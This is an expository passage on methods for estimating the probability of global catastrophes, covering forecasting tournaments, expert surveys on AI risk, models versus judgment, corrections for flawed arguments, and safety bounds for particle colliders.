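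The method also rewards forecasters for matching a bias they expect in the other team. A forecaster who believes a risk is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1% does best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect such a bias from each other. They suggest large teams so that forecasters still use valuable private information. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. They also suggest keeping team membership secret so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on an answer.

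In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the matching group and −0.34 in the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers. These results are good evidence that rewarding people for matching a panel makes them try. However, the superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy on real outcomes. This gave the matching group a target tied to those outcomes, which a panel forecasting extinction could not provide.

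Their second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the real toll had reached nearly three times that by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

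### The tournament of 2022

The largest trial of these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future.

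The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The next table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, as reported in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

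| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group were at or below | 0.25% | Almost zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group were at or above | 12% | 1% |

Disagreement within each group was larger than disagreement between the groups. The AI experts' median was 8 times the superforecasters', but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spanned a factor of 48. Reporting only the experts' median of 3% therefore leaves out most of what the tournament found.

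Few participants changed their minds despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The format may also have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex questions.

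The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk from every source. A reader who trusts reciprocal scoring could count this in favor of the superforecasters. But superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, and their advantage came from predicting each other, which is a different skill from judging how dangerous AI is.

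The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, the organizers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction. The median among those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", was about a million times lower than among those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Even an effect a thousandth as large would have changed the AI figures by a factor of 1,000.

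### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

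Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, took out 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The typical individual did no better than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat a rule that extended current trends.

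The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risk by 2100. The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one of the roughly 20 percentage points between them. The groups are therefore likely to still disagree after seeing most of the evidence this decade produces.

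### Asking the same experts again

Another weakness of surveys of AI researchers is that the sample changes between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median forecast for when AI will match people across most tasks moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. This could be because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered.

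The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) reduces this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

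Lower Brier scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, one of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 30% scores 0.49. One result is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but LEAP's many questions will gradually produce a track record.

LEAP also shows how easily readers can misunderstand a question about other people's opinions. The first report said that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. Those are different quantities, just as a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

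In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
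| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This design separates disagreement about how fast progress will be from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. The climate studies made a similar separation by fixing the amount of warming. Two people can both give an overall estimate of 6% when one expects rapid progress with moderate danger and the other expects slow progress with great danger.

The fivefold difference by 2100 may not be the effect of faster AI progress, though. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, even if she thinks mandates save lives, because governments impose them when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world with weak regulation, and weak regulation would itself raise the danger.

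### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this kind of record gives almost no information about the accuracy of forecasts of very rare events. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such forecasts, but their statistical argument can be checked separately from that conclusion.

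In one thought experiment, a forecaster, F, always knows the true probability of an event. A second forecaster, G, knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of having the better average score?

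The answer depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters receive the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores about −0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% scores about −0.001. F's advantage is therefore tiny and exists only for the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%. Averaged over all events, it is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025.

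Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so chance variation in which events happen far outweighs this advantage. They estimate that detecting it would take about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. These are rough orders of magnitude, and including the constants they dropped makes the numbers larger.

If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%. The variance of the difference between their scores is then also about 0.01²/4 per question. The number of questions for a 95% chance is about 2.7 times the variance divided by the square of the average advantage:

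2.7 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

| Scoring rule | Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate | Different questions, with the constants | The same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | About 110,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | About 80,000 |

If there were 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events would happen. F would gain roughly 5 points in total from the events that don't happen and lose about 2.5 on the five that do. F's lead of 2.5 points would therefore depend on a few rare events. Sharing the questions makes the task about 1,000 times easier than the original estimate, but 100,000 questions is still far more than is feasible, since the 2022 tournament had 172.

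Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, however, when they call a systematic overestimate of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Most of those 100,000 questions are about events that are not rare, so they do little to help detect it. If organizers could ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough. A large overestimate could be detected with even fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were the correct probability for every event, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. The organizers would need to choose the events before knowing the outcomes, but compiling a list of 300 unlikely events is feasible.

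Such a test would show whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk from AI, because a good record on bank failures or volcanic eruptions may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this objection, and adding questions to the test can't resolve it. They think reciprocal scoring can't resolve it either, and the medians published after the 2022 tournament may now make matters worse by giving future forecasters an obvious number to copy.

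They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that someone with only a vague range in mind should report a figure near the top of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects the best score if she reports the average, about 0.5%. That is half her higher figure and 5,000 times her lower one, but it is also the correct probability given her beliefs.

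## Do models or expert judgments deserve more trust?

The disputes over nuclear winter, the Atlantic and COVID-19 are mostly about calculations, whereas nearly all published figures for an AI catastrophe are opinions. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. That group included every source on AI. A careful elicitation of opinions can still beat a crude model. Which deserves more trust depends on how much of the question the data cover and how well people did the work.

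### The case for models

Other researchers can examine a written calculation by changing one input, leaving the rest alone and measuring the effect. The Los Alamos team put its rivals' soot into its own climate simulation, Morr and colleagues removed the Ditlevsens' penalty, and McCowan added a missing condition to the virus calculation. Nobody can do this with an expert's estimate that a risk is 10%, because if we ask what the figure would be without one piece of evidence, the expert can only give us another opinion.

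The combined estimates of a group of experts, unlike the steps of a calculation, also don't have to be consistent with each other. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. One says 90% and 10%, another 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues warn about this inconsistency, which lets an organizer publish either 25% or 9% as the panel's view.

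When there are enough past events to count, their frequency can also correct the natural mistake of giving a rare event too high a probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes. Asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, he answers 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

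### The case for judgment

A model includes only what its builders put in, but experts can also consider what it may have left out or gotten wrong. For example, an oceanographer who suspects that climate models all make the Atlantic circulation too stable can raise her estimate of the chance that it will collapse without waiting for a better model.

Judgment matters most when a calculation goes far beyond its data. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of attacks fell steadily as the death toll rose. Extending that line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the line has to continue for seven more. The line's slope exponent varied from 1.5 to 3 during the period, and over seven powers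 of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power 1.5 × 7). Someone judging the risk can also consider that future attackers may have engineered viruses, which is relevant evidence missing from all 13,000 cases.

A good interviewer can also get experts to explain their reasons. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it, a claim others can examine. However, Manheim's questions all pushed the experts towards accepting that such a disease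 was possible, and a different interviewer might have pushed them the other way.

### Judgment hidden in model inputs

In each of the three disputes, part of the answer came from a choice that somebody made before running the calculation.

| Dispute | The choice | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Toon and colleagues halved the fuel in South Asian cities because they had little local data | Without the halving, 5 million tonnes of soot would become 10 million |
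| Atlantic circulation | The Ditlevsens penalized low values of A to keep the calculation stable | Without the penalty, the interval ends in 2834 or later instead of 2109 |
| COVID-19 | Pekar and colleagues required the lineages to be similar in size for one introduction but not for two | With the condition on both sides, the Bayes factor falls from 4.3 to 0.5 |

None of these choices came from a measurement. Outsiders could find and reverse them because the calculations were written down, which supports the case for models. But the second and third were hard to spot, and full critiques of them took about three years to appear.

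Simple models leave even more room for such choices. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and later Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic. According to Beard and colleagues, both estimates used the same toy model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. The estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. If both inputs contributed equally to the gap, each would differ more than 3,000-fold. Such gaps arise partly because researchers must decide which past accidents are still relevant. Fouchier argued that laboratories had become safer, so old records would overstate the danger.

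### Judgments that lean on models and on each other

Experts read the modeling literature, so their opinions are rarely separate evidence. For example, Rahmstorf's "more than 50%" for an Atlantic shutdown falls within the range of shares that climate models gave. According to Beard and colleagues, Nick Bostrom appears to have started his published estimate of existential risk from a philosophical argument and then adjusted it for other evidence.

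That starting point was probably a version of the *doomsday argument*, which treats the present as a random moment in human history. On that assumption, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of that history, so a species about 200,000 years old has a 2.5% chance of lasting less than another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. If an expert starts from one of these figures, the expert's estimate will partly reflect it, and readers may mistake that estimate for an independent opinion.

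People also base their estimates on whatever number they saw last. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number that was several months old. Their median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times that figure, and the real total was $30.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to a more recent figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old number may explain about 40% of the error.

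Such anchoring may also explain why, in the public survey, people who answered in odds gave far lower chances of extinction than people who answered in percentages. Before asking for odds, the organizers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and titotal thinks these examples helped draw people towards very small numbers.

titotal also worries that one prominent thinker's guess of 5% can become the moderate position because others copy it. The example is hypothetical, but the statistics show why copying matters. If *n* experts' errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, averaging them is worth as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

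People can also reuse an estimate for a different purpose. Rowe and Beard point out that people sometimes produce a figure to raise awareness or to decide how much weight an economic analysis should give the future. Others may then use it to allocate money between risks, which requires much more accuracy.

### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on four criteria: how well a method uses the limited evidence (*rigor*), how well it handles and reports doubt (*uncertainty*), how easily a small research group can apply it (*accessibility*), and how much its results help decision-makers (*utility*).

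| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, like Weinberg's reactor tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
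| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions, as in Cooke's model | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network extends a fault tree by letting the chance of one failure depend on whether others occur. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as its probability. Prediction markets work badly for extinction because people who bet on it could not collect their winnings.

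Neither models nor expert judgments deserve more trust as a group. On every criterion except accessibility, Beard's team rated adapted large-scale models highest and structured elicitation above toy models. They gave weighted opinions a low rating because they doubted that anyone could test experts' skill at predicting events that have never happened, although several studies found that Cooke's method of weighting opinions predicts better than a simple average.

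Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a reply that accepted much of this but found that methods that are easier to use tend to be lower in quality. The ratings mostly fit this pattern. The three easiest methods never score above "low/medium" on any other criterion, and the hardest scores "high" on all the others. The main exception is weighted opinions, which are both difficult to use and poorly rated. Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should design their work around real decisions.

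Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept Baum's trade-off between ease and quality but reply that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this with evidence that an hour of training in probability noticeably improves forecasts, and that a few hours can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. They also complain that researchers often fail to state their reasoning or doubts because doing so might hurt their reputations, even though it would take little effort. Baum's trade-off seems right for methods that people apply well, but many published estimates fall short of that. Researchers could improve those estimates with little effort before having to choose between ease and quality.

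Baum's other main contribution was to separate the chance of an event from its severity:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that the event is severe enough

The probability of nuclear war depends on leaders, crises and accidents, while the harm it would cause depends partly on soot and harvests. A climate model can help estimate the harm but is almost no use for estimating the probability, so it makes sense to choose a method for each separately.

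### AI forecasts that have come due

AI progress is one of the rare subjects on which forecasts from judgment can be compared with simple models. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

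In August 2025, Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

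These forecasters could have done better by extrapolating a simple trend, but only if they had chosen the right one. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued.

Extending a trend is mechanical, but someone has to decide where the trend begins, and FrontierMath shows how much this choice matters. According to Epoch AI, the top score was 2% when the 2025 survey opened, 24% after OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of the year. Because a score can't exceed 100%, one way to extend the trend is to assume that the odds of a correct answer grow at a constant rate. If we start from 2%, the odds grew about 34-fold in a year, and nine more months of that growth would give 91%, close to the actual 94%. If we start from 24%, the odds only doubled, and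 the same method gives 55%.

Revenue grew faster than even the recent trend. The three companies' revenue rose about 4.8-fold in 2025, and growth at that rate would have brought it to about $75 billion by the end of July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Extrapolating the trend still gave a better forecast than the superforecasters did. It gave about $145 billion for the end of 2026, while the superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison may be unfair to the superforecasters, who may have answered before anyone knew the 2025 total.

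These results are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of test scores, revenue and solved problems all turn out too low together, so the misses over those 18 months are closer to one surprise than to ten independent ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included his own failures. Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

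### Why near-term accuracy transfers only weakly

Baum's formula helps explain why a good record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about catastrophe. Test scores help show how soon AI could become dangerous, but they are much less informative about whether people could control it. Suppose two forecasters both raise their chance of very powerful AI by 2040 from 50% to 90%. One thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so her overall estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. The other thinks the chance is 20%, so his rises from 10% to 18%. Their estimates still differ 20-fold, even though they agree about progress.

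In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of existential risk. In a survey that Epoch AI examined, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can predict AI test scores well and still think the tests are a poor guide to what AI will do in the world.

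Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' success fell significantly on questions about events more than 12 months ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good average record therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy where errors would do the most harm.

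Todd's results should still affect how we read some low estimates. They weaken a superforecaster's case for giving AI a very low chance of causing extinction if she relied on progress being slow, but not if she expected rapid progress and thought people would keep control of AI.

### When each is the better guide

Models deserve more trust when past data or well-tested physics cover the question and outsiders can rerun the calculation. For example, astronomers can use models to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Expert judgment is more useful for estimating whether people would manage to deflect one, because that depends on governments and engineers. Judgment also deserves more trust when specialists know of a flaw that all the models share, provided that they answer independently and give their reasons. There is no accepted model of extinction from AI, so judgment is the main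 source of estimates. The lack of a model doesn't make that judgment more trustworthy, and experts have had no feedback on their past answers.

Publishing both kinds of estimate together would help readers see what each one adds. If a model gives 0.1% and a panel of experts gives 5%, the experts can explain the fifty-fold gap. They may name a process that the model leaves out, which modelers can then add and test. If they can't name anything, it becomes more likely that the gap came from how the panel's organizers asked the question.

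It also matters whether experts see a model's result before or after they give their own estimates. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had compared methods for estimating existential risk, suggested showing experts the results of every method before asking for their overall assessment. Beard and colleagues objected that this would make different approaches more alike and could introduce bias. Organizers could avoid the problem by recording the experts' answers before showing them the model's result. If the two agreed, readers would know that the experts had not copied the result, although the experts might still have relied on earlier models of the same kind.

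## How can a number be bounded when the model behind it may be wrong?

The Ditlevsens' penalty and the missing condition in the virus calculation both got past peer review. A reader of a new estimate can't know whether it contains a similar mistake, but can allow for the chance that it does. This matters most for very small risks, because a hidden mistake may be much more likely than the disaster itself.

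### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full chance has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. Adding the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens, which is about one in a billion, barely changes the total, so the reader's estimate is about 1,000 times the report's.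 It would still be one in a million if the report had put the chance at zero.

With the same inputs, a calculated risk of 10% would barely change. The correction therefore matters less for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes. The correction can also lower a very high estimate. If an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is only 5% if it is flawed, the overall chance is about 90%.

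### Where the other two inputs come from

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They assumed that risk analysts are more careful, and thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

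An argument can fail even when its arithmetic is correct, because its theory or model may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that lacked radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

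Error rates from biomedical retractions and drug doses are weak evidence about error rates in physics or climate science. Many errors are also harmless. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but these were largely slips in rounding and copying. The chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw must therefore be estimated using the same definition of a flaw. A reader who counts every slip should assume a much lower chance of disaster given a flaw than one who counts only serious errors, because most slips leave the conclusion intact.

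The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest input to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what it should be in the case they examined. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can supply this number, so anyone who follows the advice ends up with a guess. The next table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

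| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The guess changes the answer 100,000-fold, so the objection is right that the formula can't produce a reliable new estimate. The formula is still useful for rejecting an existing estimate, because anyone who relies on the figure of one in a billion has to argue that the chance of disaster would stay below about one in a million even if the calculation were wrong.

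Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that the argument was wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

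### Early safety bounds for particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and might keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

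The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek, to investigate. They concluded that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. In the first version of the report, they used this fact to derive upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year run. The limits ranged from 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and the physicists described even the weakest as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

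Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous strangelets produced there would eventually have ended up inside new stars and destroyed them, so the observed rate of supernovas limits how often such strangelets can form. They calculated that the chance of disaster at RHIC was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

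Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed that these reassurances did not follow from the numbers. A risk at Dar and colleagues' limit would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) also multiplies the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' limit allows for 120. The Brookhaven report's weakest limit allows for 60,000, even after a refined calculation made it ten times stricter. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. After his criticisms, the Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring descriptions from their report, but he knew of no effort by the laboratory to seek approval again.

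These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. He argued that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high. For comparison, he cited British rules for nuclear waste, which don't allow more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaled to the world's population, the same rule would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 10^15 of killing everyone. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

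Kent's standard is very hard to meet if we also accept the formula from *Probing the Improbable*. If an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. Kent had made a related point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high in this setting. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the calculated limit.

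### Black holes and dense stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might produce microscopic black holes. This could happen if, as some speculative theories propose, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. According to Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on such black holes evaporating. Physicists widely expect this process, called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it.

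The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is evidence that the LHC is safe, but it can't rule out danger from slow, neutral black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth. But the LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of what they produce could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so a black hole made this way would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and, if it had no electric charge, would pass straight through the Earth.

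Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built an argument in layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly. Physicists have derived this in several different ways.
2. If they don't evaporate, most would start with an electric charge. The Earth or the Sun would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although similar quantum principles govern both processes.
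3. If stable, neutral black holes exist anyway, they would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to damage the Earth, unless the extra-strong gravity reaches beyond about 20 nanometers. But if it reaches beyond about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

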